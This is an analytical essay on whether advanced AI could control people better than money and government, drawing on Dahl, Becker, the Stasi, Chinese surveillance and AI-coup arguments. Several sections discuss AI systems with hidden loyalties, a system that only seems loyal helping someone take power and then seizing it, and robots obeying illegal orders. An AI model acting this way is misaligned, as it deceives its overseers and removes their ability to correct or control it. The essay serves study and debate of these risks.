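# Could advanced AI control people more effectively than money and government do now?

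## How money and government control people now

Controlling people means getting them to do what they otherwise would not, by watching them, rewarding them, cutting them off from something they need, or forcing them. In most countries, this control depends on money and government. Employers pay wages and can stop paying them, lenders grant or refuse credit, banks carry payments, and benefit offices set conditions for support. Tax authorities, police and courts back them up. Advanced AI, meaning today's most capable models and agents and the stronger ones their developers expect to follow, might do some of this work better than people and paperwork do now.

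People might use AI to control others, or AI systems might do the controlling themselves. In the first case, a ruler, company or agency would give the orders, and software would watch people, sort them and perhaps use force against them. In the second, no person would be able to direct or remove the AI systems. A society could move gradually from one to the other, but evidence for one is often no evidence for the other. If a camera network helps a police chief find dissidents, it does not follow that the software will one day stop following the chief's commands.

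### What counts as control

The American political scientist Robert Dahl defined power in *The Concept of Power* (1957). A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. A man who stands on a street corner and "commands" drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who sends the traffic down a side street does have power over the drivers.

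Dahl also measured A's power over B as the probability that B acts in a certain way if A does something, minus the probability that B acts that way if A does nothing. In his example, a student named Jones has about a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request from his professor doesn't change that, but a threat to fail him raises it to 99%, so the professor's power over Jones's reading is 0.99 minus 0.01, or 0.98. The figure is negative if A's action makes B less likely to do what A wants, as with a son who goes swimming whenever his father asks him to mow the lawn. It is easy to forget to subtract what B would have done anyway. Most people would not rob a shop even if nobody were watching, so a security firm that takes credit for their honesty is claiming power it doesn't have.

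Dahl used "power", "influence" and "control" interchangeably for convenience, but comparing AI with money and government requires a narrower sense of control. If the professor describes the book so well that Jones wants to read it, that is influence rather than control, because nobody has watched, paid, excluded or forced him. Control also differs from harm. A worker who loses a job because customers stopped buying the product is harmed but not controlled, since nobody was trying to make that worker do anything. The drivers whom the policeman diverts are controlled, though they lose perhaps a minute. Dahl also confined power to relations among human beings and their organisations, so applying his definition to AI that controls people extends it to an actor he left out.

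### What each mechanism can make a person do

In return for a wage, workers let an employer decide when they arrive, what they wear, what they say to customers and which task they do next. Workers who disobey can be dismissed, and the strength of that threat depends on what they would lose by moving to another job. For this reason, some economists treat high pay as a substitute for supervision. Pay is also a reward, and rewards can influence behavior that threats do not. *Perceptual Deterrence* (2024), a review of research on sanctions that the social psychologist Tom Tyler wrote for a US military project, describes employees whom he and a colleague had studied. Both sanctions and incentives affected whether those employees followed the rules, but their job performance responded mainly to incentives.

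Lenders have the most control over borrowers before making a loan and after a missed payment. Applicants disclose their income and debts and may pledge a house as collateral. Once they have the loan, they have to keep earning to repay it, so people with mortgages think harder before quitting a job or going on strike.

Banks and payment companies control people by cutting them off from something they need. By freezing an account, they can make a customer produce documents or make a shop drop a line of goods. People can get around this control by using cash, which leaves no record. In *Crime and Punishment* (1974), the economist Gary Becker used cash as evidence of lawbreaking. Currency in circulation rose from 5% of American consumer spending in 1929 to 8% in 1965, although credit cards were spreading, and he attributed the rise to illegal activity. Government control over foreign currency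 goes further. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), the economist Friedrich Hayek observed that most people are indifferent to it, but he thought it a decisive step towards tyranny, because people who cannot obtain foreign money cannot travel, buy foreign books or escape.

A benefit office can make a claimant attend appointments, apply for jobs and report who lives in the household. The payments are often small, but they give the office a good deal of control because the claimant may have nothing else to live on. Hayek supported a guaranteed minimum of food, shelter and clothing, but left open whether people who depend on it should indefinitely have all the same liberties as everyone else.

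Taxes make people hand over money and keep records so that officials can check the amount. A tax on cigarettes or fuel also influences what they buy. Tax collection depends heavily on who holds the information about income. As Tyler notes, income is harder to hide where employers withhold tax from wages than in a cash economy. Withholding was introduced without AI, through a change in the law and payroll ledgers.

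Police can stop, question, search and arrest people. The law determines whom they may do this to, and it lends the same force to private parties, so a landlord can evict a tenant and a lender can repossess property. The state also controls people without locking them up. In 1965, according to figures Becker cites, about 1.3 million Americans, roughly 2% of the labour force, were on probation, on parole or in an institution. Only a third were in institutions, and the rest lived outside under conditions the state set.

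### The deterrence rule

Much of this control rests on threats. In the simplest account, people comply when the chance of being caught, times the penalty, exceeds what they would gain by breaking the rule. A fine of 1,000 with a 2% chance of detection has an expected cost of 20, so anyone who stands to gain more than 20 will take the risk. At a 60% chance of detection, the expected cost of the same fine is 600. If detection stayed at 2%, an authority would need a fine of 30,000 to match that, and many offenders could never pay it.

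The rule is a special case of the model in Becker. There a person commits an offence if its expected utility beats that of the alternatives, and the expected utility is

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y),

where p is the chance of conviction, Y is what the offence brings in, f is the punishment expressed in money, and U is the value the person sets on income. For someone indifferent to risk, U is a straight line and the sum comes down to Y − pf. Only the product of p and f then matters. A fine of 30,000 at 2% deters exactly as well as one of 1,000 at 60%, and it is much cheaper for the state, because convictions use up police, judges and juries. The model's advice for this case is to let the chance of conviction fall close to zero and raise the penalty to match. Becker thought the saving might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished so harshly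 and caught so few.

Evidence on actual offenders suggests that harsher penalties are a poor replacement for detection. Becker cited studies of seven American felonies in which the chance of conviction usually mattered more than the size of the punishment, a result that fits his model only if offenders like risk. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin argues more specifically that the certainty of being apprehended deters people much more than the severity of what follows. Tyler adds that people act on the risk they perceive, which can be far from the true one, and he cites an estimate that a perceived risk below about 30% has little or no effect. If that is roughly right, the 30,000 fine at 2% deters much less than the 1,000 fine at 60%, and may do almost nothing. This is a good reason to take cheaper detection seriously.

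The threat of punishment often has only a modest effect on behaviour. In one study of drug laws that Tyler reports, differences in perceived risk explained about 5% of the variation in drug use. Threats deter burglary for profit better than violence in the heat of the moment. When one well-publicised crackdown on drunken driving began, offences fell, but they returned to the old level as drivers learned that the real risk of being caught was still low. Tyler also finds that legitimacy, the belief that an authority is entitled to make the rules, affects obedience more than deterrence does. People who obey for that reason are not being controlled in the narrow sense, and they are easier to govern because nobody has to watch them.

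### Watchers, enforcers and ignorance

Surveillance is so expensive because people have to do it. Wages and salaries made up 85–90% of American police costs in the 1960s, according to the official commission whose figures Becker used. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, took surveillance by people about as far as it has gone. Jedlitschka's *The Lives of Others* (2012) reports that the Stasi had 91,000 full-time staff in its last years and 189,000 unofficial informants in 1989, in a country of 16.4 million. That was one staff member for every 180 inhabitants, compared with one for every 595 at the Soviet KGB. Including informants, the ratio was about one in 59. The informant figure is an estimate, and historians had earlier put it at 174,000, according to DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008). At the same ratios, a country of 100 million would need about 555,000 full-time staff and 1.15 million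 informants.

All these people also had to be willing to cooperate. Enforcers are the soldiers, police, officials and employees who carry out a ruler's or company's orders, and they can refuse, work slowly, take bribes or reveal secrets. So a ruler also has to select, pay and watch them. The Stasi applied tests of political loyalty to everyone on its payroll, from the kitchen help to the minister, according to Jens Gieseke's volume in *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*, the Stasi-Unterlagen-Archiv's official handbook on the Stasi.

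The Stasi's 280,000 helpers could not save the government once hundreds of thousands of East Germans took to the streets in the autumn of 1989. Stasi employees began to shred and burn their files, and activists occupied the buildings to stop them. In January 1990 the government dissolved the service, which had held almost unchecked power for forty years and lost it in less than four months. Jedlitschka describes officers destroying evidence, not changing sides, so the episode does little to show that enforcers defect.

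The Stasi's central card index covered six million people, about a million of them West Germans, and a single person's file could run to more than a hundred volumes. Yet Jedlitschka writes that the speed of the East German regime's collapse stunned everyone, including Stasi employees and leading politicians. Police in democracies also know too little about the people they police, though the problem is milder. Tyler faults American stop-and-frisk campaigns, in which officers stopped and searched large numbers of pedestrians, for stopping many people who had no part in crime; even in high-crime areas, only around 6% of people take part in violence. Hayek held that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among millions of people, and he expected planners to cope by sorting everyone into a few categories and ignoring the differences.

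### Exit

Markets also limit control by giving people a means of exit, which is the ability to leave one employer, lender, platform or state for another. Hayek built his case against central planning on exit. He argued that in a competitive society, a person refused by one seller or employer can turn to another, whereas a person facing a monopolist is at the monopolist's mercy. An authority that ran the whole economy would be the greatest monopolist imaginable. It would also gain a new power, because no owner can determine what a particular person earns or how that person lives while property is divided among many owners who act independently. Hayek concluded that a millionaire who might be his neighbour and perhaps his employer had far less power over him than the lowest official who could decide whether he was allowed to work. He used as an epigraph Leon Trotsky's 1937 statement that where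 the state is the sole employer, "opposition means death by slow starvation."

Control through wages also depends on workers being able to leave. Hayek quotes an American engineer with long experience of government planning, who thought a project could keep discipline only if dismissed workers could leave it for work in the wider economy. Otherwise, in the engineer's view, the only punishment left would be corporal. On this view, a sole employer cannot rely on the ordinary threat of dismissal and has to replace it with something worse.

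In the condensed edition of *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek allowed that private economic power can coerce, but denied that it ever gives anyone control over a person's whole life. *Another Road to Serfdom* (2016), a working paper on the book, objects that he looked only at the state and missed the danger in any concentration of power. The objection seems right, and Hayek's own reasoning supports it. In his account, the number of other employers protects the worker, so private ownership makes little difference to someone in a town with one factory or to a trader who depends on one payment network. Hayek himself conceded that long mass unemployment can affect many people in much the same way.

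### Five measures of effectiveness

Dahl doubted that anyone could rank two holders of power on a single scale. A professor can get ten students to attend a Friday examination with near certainty, while the New Haven police can stop about half the students who park near the professor's office from overstaying the limit. Dahl thought it was impossible to say which has more power, because there is no common unit for the kind of conduct, the number of people affected and the change in the probability that they will comply.

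Comparing AI with the existing mechanisms raises the same problem, so the comparison has to measure five things separately: how many people a method reaches, how much it changes their behavior, what it costs, how long its effect lasts, and how many people are needed to carry it out. The economist John Harsanyi argued for including costs in *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two-person bargaining games* (1962). The drunken-driving crackdown is a reason to measure duration, since its effect was real but wore off.

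The Stasi affected several million people, by Jedlitschka's estimate, and lasted forty years, but it needed a very large number of helpers. A machine that could do the same watching with a tenth of the staff would be far more effective by that last measure and would probably cost less, but it would not necessarily change people's conduct more than the Stasi did.

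## The view that AI would free rulers from needing other people

The Stasi needed about 280,000 helpers to watch East Germany. Every dictatorship also needs soldiers to hold the streets, clerks to run the ministries, and workers whose taxes pay for both. The strongest case that AI would control people better than anything before it starts from this need:

1. Every ruler so far has needed soldiers, officials, workers and taxpayers.
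2. That need gives these people bargaining power. They can refuse orders, strike, leave or change sides, and rulers make concessions to prevent this.
3. Advanced AI could do their work.
4. A ruler with such AI would therefore no longer need them, and they would lose their bargaining power.

The military part of this argument predates today's AI models. *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016), a post on the politics blog Duck of Minerva, argued that a leader who could automate repression would not have to pay a large police force or militia for its support. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He writes that autocrats today need people to carry out their orders, and that there are limits to how inhumane most people are willing to be. An autocrat with powerful AI, he argues, would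 not face those limits.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply the argument to seizures of power, in democracies as well as dictatorships, in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply it to wages and taxes in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). In each of these versions, a person or group directs the AI. On a different view, people could gradually lose control to AI systems without anyone seizing it, possibly leaving no person in charge.

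### Amodei's four tools

Amodei lists four tools that worry him most. Swarms of armed drones without human pilots could defeat foreign armies and follow every citizen of the country that controls them. AI surveillance could make sense of all the world's electronic messages and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never openly said so. Personalised propaganda could influence each person over months or years. An AI strategist, which he calls a "virtual Bismarck", could plan how to use the other three.

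The evidence for these tools is uneven. Drones already matter a great deal in Ukraine, though Amodei notes that they are not yet fully autonomous. He bases his case for the power of AI propaganda on "AI psychosis" and on people who form attachments to AI companions. But those people chose to spend hours with a chatbot, so their experiences are weak evidence for his suggestion that stronger models could essentially brainwash most of a population. Even successful propaganda would be influence rather than control in the narrow sense.

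Surveillance is the easiest of the four to picture today. Amodei thinks the US Constitution would probably allow the government to record every conversation held in public. Until now, nobody could have sorted through so many recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out the loyalties of most citizens. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he applies the same argument to commercial data. American agencies can already buy records that people have shared with private companies, through a gap in the law that predates AI. AI would let them analyse these records in bulk and learn far more from them.

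### Does a ruler's need give people power?

Rulers have always needed helpers, but it is less clear that helpers gain power from this. Serfs and slaves did most of the work in many societies but had almost no say in how their masters ran those societies, because they could not leave and their masters could punish them one at a time. Workers can bargain only if they can withhold their work, which usually requires being able to leave or act together.

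The argument is stronger for soldiers and officials, who can withhold a great deal of cooperation. Forethought attributes the rarity of coups in mature democracies to soldiers' loyalty to democratic institutions and their expectation that other soldiers will be loyal too. An officer who expects to be alone in supporting a coup has good reason not to try it. This check is weaker in dictatorships. Many people have carried out atrocities when ordered to, and the Stasi found enough recruits for forty years. AI might therefore help a dictator more by saving money and preventing leaks than by replacing people who might refuse orders.

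Drago and Laine focus more on money. They argue that states and companies look after ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in taxes or profits, and they can threaten the powerful by voting or rebelling. A government that relies on taxing its citizens' work has reason to provide schools, roads and fair courts, because these make them more productive. If AI did the work, the government could tax AI companies instead, and schools would no longer pay for themselves. Even if parents still wanted human teachers, those without incomes could not pay for them, and the state would have no financial reason to.

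Drago and Laine's main evidence comes from rentier states, which get most of their income from oil or minerals rather than from their citizens' work. Many of these states, but not all, neglect their people. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and both had autocrats who had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109.

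Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to fear. Rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, and otherwise keep the money. If they are right, the economic argument depends on the military one, because a government that no longer needed its citizens' taxes would still have to please citizens who could overthrow it. *The Intelligence Curse* replies that a ruler who gives way to threats can return to repression later, that AI would let the state spot nearly all serious threats early, and that cheap autonomous drones could make armed uprisings hopeless. The first point already applies to Oman, while the other two are predictions about AI.

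Norway is a harder case for Drago and Laine. About 30% of its state revenue comes from oil, and its sovereign wealth fund holds more than $300,000 per inhabitant, yet Norwegians have kept their political power and live very well. Drago and Laine answer that Norway had a stable democracy and a capable civil service long before it found oil. They also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is a good explanation, but it implies that institutions can protect people whose work the state doesn't need. That protection depends on soldiers and officials who accept election results. Oil did not replace them, so Norway's experience cannot show what would happen if AI did.

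People can at least check the economic half's prediction. If governments came to depend on taxes from AI companies as Norway or Saudi Arabia depends on oil, Drago and Laine would take that as a sign that the curse had begun. In 2022, corporate taxes made up an average of 11.5% of government revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

### How much of the work AI would have to do

Forethought's argument is about AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, together with robots that can replace soldiers and manual workers. Forethought's April 2025 report said this was far beyond the systems of the time. It estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run between 1 and 10 billion copies of a human-level system. Each copy would work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would do the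 work of 5 to 50 billion people. The estimate assumes that each copy will need no more computation than a human brain.

Physical work is a bigger obstacle, because even a billion AI workers running as software could not physically control a street. The report cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, but it adds that robots need significant technical progress to match people at every task. People also have to make the chips, repair the robots and keep the power stations running. Until machines do that too, a ruler who had dismissed the army would depend on engineers and technicians instead. There would be far fewer of them than soldiers in an army, and each might have more bargaining power than a soldier has now.

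However, a ruler might not need to replace everyone. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when other forces did not step in. Partial automation could therefore be dangerous long before an economy could run without workers. This makes the military part of the argument more urgent than the part about wages and taxes, which depends on AI replacing most of the workforce.

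### Would the machines obey?

Even an enormous AI workforce is useless to a ruler if it refuses orders. Forethought expects considerable pressure to make AI systems in armies and governments follow the law rather than their leaders, but gives several reasons why that pressure might fail. Leaders have real authority and would push for systems that obey them, especially in a crisis. Laws, orders and ethics often conflict, and it is hard to specify in advance what a system should do in a constitutional dispute. In one Forethought scenario, developers train military robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, and the robots sometimes obey an illegal order. Developers could also build systems with a hidden loyalty to one person, or a few leaders could keep the most capable systems for themselves.

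Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons is that there would be too few "fingers on the button". Some simple arithmetic shows why the number matters. Suppose an unlawful order needs n commanders to cooperate, and each independently refuses with probability q. The chance that all of them comply is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

If each commander independently has a 10% chance of refusing an order, two will both comply 81% of the time, ten will all comply about 35% of the time, and a hundred will almost never all comply. Real soldiers watch what others do, so the chance that all comply falls more slowly as their number grows. Copies of a single AI model would be an extreme case of this. Given the same order in the same circumstances, they would probably all respond in much the same way, so a million copies would be little more of a check on a ruler than one commander.

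Much would then depend on how developers had trained that one model. If they had trained it well, it might refuse an unlawful order more reliably than any army, and experiments can test whether AI systems refuse such orders. Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several suppliers and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. Both measures raise n. Amodei proposes letting a court or legal panel switch off autonomous weapons, or training the weapons to comply with lawful oversight.

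A more basic objection is that nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend, a problem known as alignment. Forethought replies that the risk of a coup exists either way. If developers solve the problem, they can align AI with one person instead of with the public good. If they fail without noticing, a system that only seems loyal might help someone take power and later seize it for itself. This is a good reply about coups, but it does not show that AI would free rulers from needing others. In the second case, the ruler would depend on a machine instead of on people, and would lose power to it.

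### How far ahead a ruler would have to be

Forethought accepts that a small group would still struggle to take over a country if everyone had equally powerful AI, because others could hold it in check. But it expects access to become more concentrated. Training the largest models is becoming too expensive for all but a few organisations. Once AI can do AI research, the leading project may get far ahead of its rivals, and governments may merge projects for security. Fewer people inside a company could have access too, if AI replaces the researchers who now work with its best models. Forethought thinks a single dominant project would make a coup considerably more likely, but it sees a serious risk even if there are several.

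Amodei answers two objections about rivals. The first is that a country with nuclear weapons could deter an attacker. He replies that the attacker might use powerful AI to get around the deterrent, or might take over the country through surveillance and propaganda without a nuclear response ever making sense. The second is that people could develop defences, such as drones to fight drones. He agrees, but thinks this would take AI about as powerful as the attacker's, so safety would depend on a balance of power among those who have such AI.

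Such a balance might protect countries from each other without protecting people from their own governments. Amodei compares the result to *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, George Orwell's novel in which rival empires hold each other off while each represses its own population. To do this, a government would only need much better AI than its citizens could get, even if other countries had better AI still. So the objection that no one will get far ahead is a strong reply to fears of a world dictatorship, but it does little to address the risk of many ordinary dictatorships that are harder to overthrow.

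The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who is more worried than Amodei about AI systems taking over, doubts that a balance would hold at all. In *On the Adolescence of Technology*, he argues that power among people has stayed roughly balanced because each person can be in only one place, has limited abilities, relies on others and eventually dies. Most of those limits would not apply to AI systems, because they can be copied and scaled up.

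### Why such rule might last

In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether the main totalitarian regimes ended by chance or because of some inherent weakness. In extracts published on Econlib (2005), he concluded that "succession is the key to longevity". The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China let its people return to relatively normal lives after Mao. A regime could try to raise successors who would never doubt it. But while freer countries exist, it has to let future leaders learn from them or fall behind, and what they learn may turn them against the system. Caplan therefore thought the two great dangers were a technology that solved the problem of succession and a move towards world government.

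AI might be such a technology. *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how. A human institution changes as its members die, and as they forget or reinterpret its founding aims. Computers can store many copies of a detailed description of those aims, or of a trained AI system that embodies them, and correct errors by comparing the copies. Successive generations of AI could then apply the original aims to new situations, and if one began to depart from them, the institution could restore an earlier version. The paper argues that such an institution could last for millions of years if it could also defend itself against every outside threat.

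AI could also protect rulers from defection, the other way regimes lose power from within. Forethought argues that after a coup, the new ruler could replace even close allies with AI systems and so no longer need anyone's support.

These arguments show how a regime could last if certain demanding conditions held. Developers would have to solve the alignment problem well enough to trust AI with a state for generations, and the regime would have to eliminate or outmatch every rival. An unchanging institution would also preserve its founder's mistakes. Holden Karnofsky argued in a series of essays that this could be the most important century in history, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* he called lock-in a weak point of his case and described his own treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

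In a passage he quoted on Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more. He called this a guess, and he made it long before today's AI, but it shows that someone can take permanent dictatorship seriously and still think it unlikely. A regime that lasted sixty years instead of thirty would also be a disaster for the people living under it, and would require much less of AI.

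### Fearmongering and taking sides

The Decoder reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun and David Sacks, who advised the Trump administration on AI, have accused Anthropic of spreading fear to shape regulation in its favour. Amodei rejects the charge. Anthropic has a commercial interest in which rules governments adopt, which is a reason to check his claims carefully but does not make them false. The 2016 blog post made the central point about enforcers five years before Anthropic existed. Amodei also lists AI companies, by implication including his own, among the groups that might misuse these tools, which he would be unlikely to do if he only wanted to promote Anthropic. *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence*, a UIC Law Library review, makes the better criticism that he treats the commercial race to build powerful AI as inevitable when it is a choice made by leaders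 like him.

Others object that Amodei is arming one side. He wants democracies to deny China advanced chips and the machines for making them, and to use AI for their own defence. Mowshowitz supports the export controls but thinks this adversarial approach makes a good outcome less likely. He adds that the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others is presumably the United States.

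Amodei's argument that AI weapons are dangerous because so few people are needed to operate them also applies to elected governments. He accepts this and ranks democracies with advanced AI second on his list of threats, after the Chinese Communist Party. He would ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda and, in his later essay, the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. But judges, officials and soldiers would have to enforce those bans against a government that might no longer need their cooperation. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar concede that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, and they want governments and AI companies to put safeguards in place before AI can give meaningful help with a coup.

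## The view that AI only strengthens those who already hold money and office

Many scholars of surveillance and technology think the power to use AI on people matters far more than the AI itself. A bank can refuse a loan because it owns the money, and a consulate can refuse a visa because the law gives it that decision. Both had these powers long before AI, and software that helps them decide makes the powers cheaper and quicker to use. A stranger with a much better model might predict exactly which borrowers will default but could not make them do anything.

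The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian argues in *How AI and surveillance capitalism are undermining democracy* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) that prediction is powerful and lucrative when the people who use it can also control what happens next, as a bank does with a loan. His opening example is "Catch and Revoke", a US State Department programme that Axios reported in March 2025. The department wanted AI to help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students for signs of sympathy with terrorists. AI made the accounts easier to review, but students had reason to delete their posts only because the department could revoke their visas.

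Grain grading in nineteenth-century Chicago strengthened people who already held economic power, without any computers. Traders sorted grain into a few broad grades, and the owners of the grain elevators bought from farmers and mixed good grain with poor until the mixture just qualified for a better price. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to explain how such a technical-looking system was rigged. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi retell this case in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), which treats AI as a successor to bureaucracies and markets. A better way of grading grain would still have favoured the elevator owners if they had controlled it.

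### China's informants

The political scientist Minxin Pei, in *The Sentinel State* (2024), describes Chinese surveillance as above all the work of people. China also has about 700 million surveillance cameras, one for every two citizens, according to Valentin Weber's *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (2025). If technology could replace informants, it should have done so there.

Pei compiled his figures from yearbooks that local governments publish. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), he estimates that China has between 9.8 and 15.4 million ordinary informants, not counting the spies the police recruit themselves. Two official blacklists include between 7.3 and 12.7 million people, slightly under 1% of the population. The main domestic security agency probably has only about 100,000 agents, he said in The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024).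 To match the Stasi's ratio of agents to population, China would need 8.4 million.

These figures mean China has one ordinary informant for every 91 to 143 people, compared with one for every 87 in East Germany. Thirty years of new technology have hardly reduced the need for informants. China's full-time staff is much smaller, at about one agent for every 14,000 people compared with one for every 180 in East Germany, though the Chinese figure leaves out the Ministry of State Security and the ordinary police who share the work.

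Pei attributes the small staff to the Communist Party's organisation. Party committees spread the work among universities, neighbourhood committees and state-owned companies, and most informants are unpaid. When Rachel Cheung asked him what they get in return (*Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State*, 2024), he answered that the Party controls the economy and people's future opportunities, and can punish those who refuse to help. So the Party recruits many informants through the threat of exclusion, which it also uses to control the people they watch.

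Informants do less against dissidents than one might expect from their number. Only about 3% of what ordinary informants report concerns political targets, and the rest is general news about society. But people also do the closest surveillance. Around politically sensitive dates, local authorities may assign a team of five to watch a single target.

Pei thinks technology makes China's surveillance system more powerful than the Stasi's. If someone travels from Beijing to Shanghai, the police there can locate them as soon as they switch on their phone. This requires phone records and a database, but not advanced AI. He considers cameras easier to evade than informants, because a mask or hat can make facial recognition very hard, while people don't know which of their colleagues are informants.

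Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) also stress the neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations behind China's digital tools in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, a commentary for the Peace Research Institute Oslo. They add that recorded protests have kept rising as digital control has grown. This is weaker evidence than it looks because, as they acknowledge, surveillance may have prevented other protests, and nobody knows how many there would have been without it.

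### Companies that sell predictions

Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) is about companies that profit from predicting what people will do. She describes an economic order that "claims human experience as free raw material" for hidden extraction, prediction and sales (quoted in Skidelsky, *Creeping Toward Dystopia*, 2023). She also describes a growing partnership between these companies and government. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, American security agencies encouraged these technologies and took them over in pursuit of "total knowledge" of people's lives.

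Prediction leads to steering because some buyers want to change what people do as well as predict it. Venkatasubramanian calls the result a surveillance ratchet. Each prediction requires data about many people, and the company that collected the data can sell it to others who want to make their own predictions. AI makes the data more useful, which increases demand for it.

Zuboff claims more novelty than Pei does, since she calls surveillance capitalism a new economic order. But it rests on ownership and contracts, and companies built it before today's AI models existed. Much of what companies do to steer people, such as advertising, is influence rather than control. A profile becomes a means of control when it reaches an employer, insurer or immigration officer who can refuse the person a job, insurance or entry.

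Bloom (2025) goes further in *Capitalism Reloaded* and argues that financiers, technology companies and governments deliberately cultivate insecurity and then profit from managing it. The profit motive helps explain why companies sell surveillance tools to governments of every kind. The claim that these groups create the insecurity on purpose is much harder to test, because almost any crisis followed by a security contract would seem to fit it.

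### Slow institutions

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society, but over decades. A new capability has little effect until someone builds a product around it, people learn to use it, and organisations change their routines. Before a police force could rely on a model that summarises video, for example, it would have to buy a product, connect it to its records, train its officers and persuade courts to accept the results. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to stay in control throughout, and AI's harms to resemble those of earlier technologies under capitalism, such as inequality.

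Institutions can be slow to adopt new technology. Their 2025 guide to the essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, notes that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, and that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after the models' release. The ChatGPT figure is less relevant to control, because those users could choose whether to use the models, whereas a minister can order a department to adopt a tool.

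Slow adoption also gives less protection against people who don't care about doing the job properly. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept that attackers can skip the slow work of changing an organisation. They mean hackers and bioterrorists, but a small team with a president's backing can skip much of it too. Farrell and Shalizi describe how DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project, used language models for many government tasks, often very badly. Even when software makes many mistakes, people can lose their jobs or visas if someone with authority acts on its output.

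### Who can stop the people in charge

If authority is decisive, anyone judging how dangerous a system is should ask who can use it to cut people off, and who can stop them, before asking how good the model is. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) offer some support for this in *From Democracies to Autocracies*. They compared six AI systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia, and concluded that AI is not the source of authoritarian practices but can make them worse by extending their reach, lowering their cost and hiding who is responsible.

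They also find that the harm does not depend on highly capable models. In China's Xinjiang region, where the authorities have detained large numbers of Uyghurs, advanced cameras feed a police platform that uses simple rules to decide whom to detain.

Two of the systems show how much their effects depend on who can intervene. Moscow introduced Sfera as a way for metro passengers to pay with their faces. By 2022 the authorities had used it to detain 141 residents for taking part in protests, and Russian law exempts law enforcement from its restrictions on biometric data. Amsterdam built SlimmeCheck to detect welfare fraud. Tests showed that it was more likely to wrongly flag people who were not Dutch, and city officials scrapped it after a series of audits. A more accurate model would not have protected Moscow's protesters, since the police would have identified more of them.

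Democracy alone does not guarantee such checks. American police must log a reason when they search the number-plate records of the company Flock Safety, but many enter reasons too vague for auditors to learn much from.

Sania and colleagues looked for features that enable authoritarian practices and left the features that might prevent them for later work. The six cases show that weak models can be enough for repression, but they cannot show that stronger models would add little.

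### Powers that nobody could afford to use

Even if AI only makes existing powers cheaper and quicker to use, that can be a very large change. Governments and companies have many legal powers that they seldom use because staff cost too much. Suppose an official needs two hours to review one person's public posts and records, and works 2,000 hours a year. Reviewing 50,000 foreign students in a year would take 50 officials, which a rich government could afford without AI. Reviewing 300 million people would take 300,000 officials, more than all the Stasi's staff and informants together. If AI did most of the reading and left an official ten seconds per person, about 420 officials could do it. The whole population would then have reason to be careful about what it wrote, without any change in the law.

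Pei disputes that technology saves money. Cameras need constant cleaning in a dusty country, networks break down, and the local governments that pay about 85% of China's domestic security costs are short of cash. The argument is convincing for cameras but much less so for software that reads messages a company has already stored.

His better reply is that somebody has to act on what the software finds. He thinks China's system works while it watches about 1% of the population, and that watching another 1% could overwhelm it. Software could flag those extra people at little cost, but officers would still have to visit, question and detain them.

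Excluding people from services takes fewer officers. Weber raises the possibility that an AI agent (software that takes actions as well as giving answers) could block a dissident's transport payments but still let them buy food from the same account. China's courts already stop debtors from buying some tickets, using little more than a list. AI could make such restrictions more precise and easier to adjust, but the power would still come from the Party's authority over the payment company.

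A fall in cost could matter most for governments that have never had anything like China's network. Pei thinks they won't achieve the same control, because they can import China's cameras but not its Communist Party. Carrozza and colleagues reply that ready-made surveillance packages let these governments quickly gain powers that would otherwise have taken decades to build. Both claims can be true, since a government could fall well short of China and still control its people far more closely than before.

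### Evidence from weaker systems

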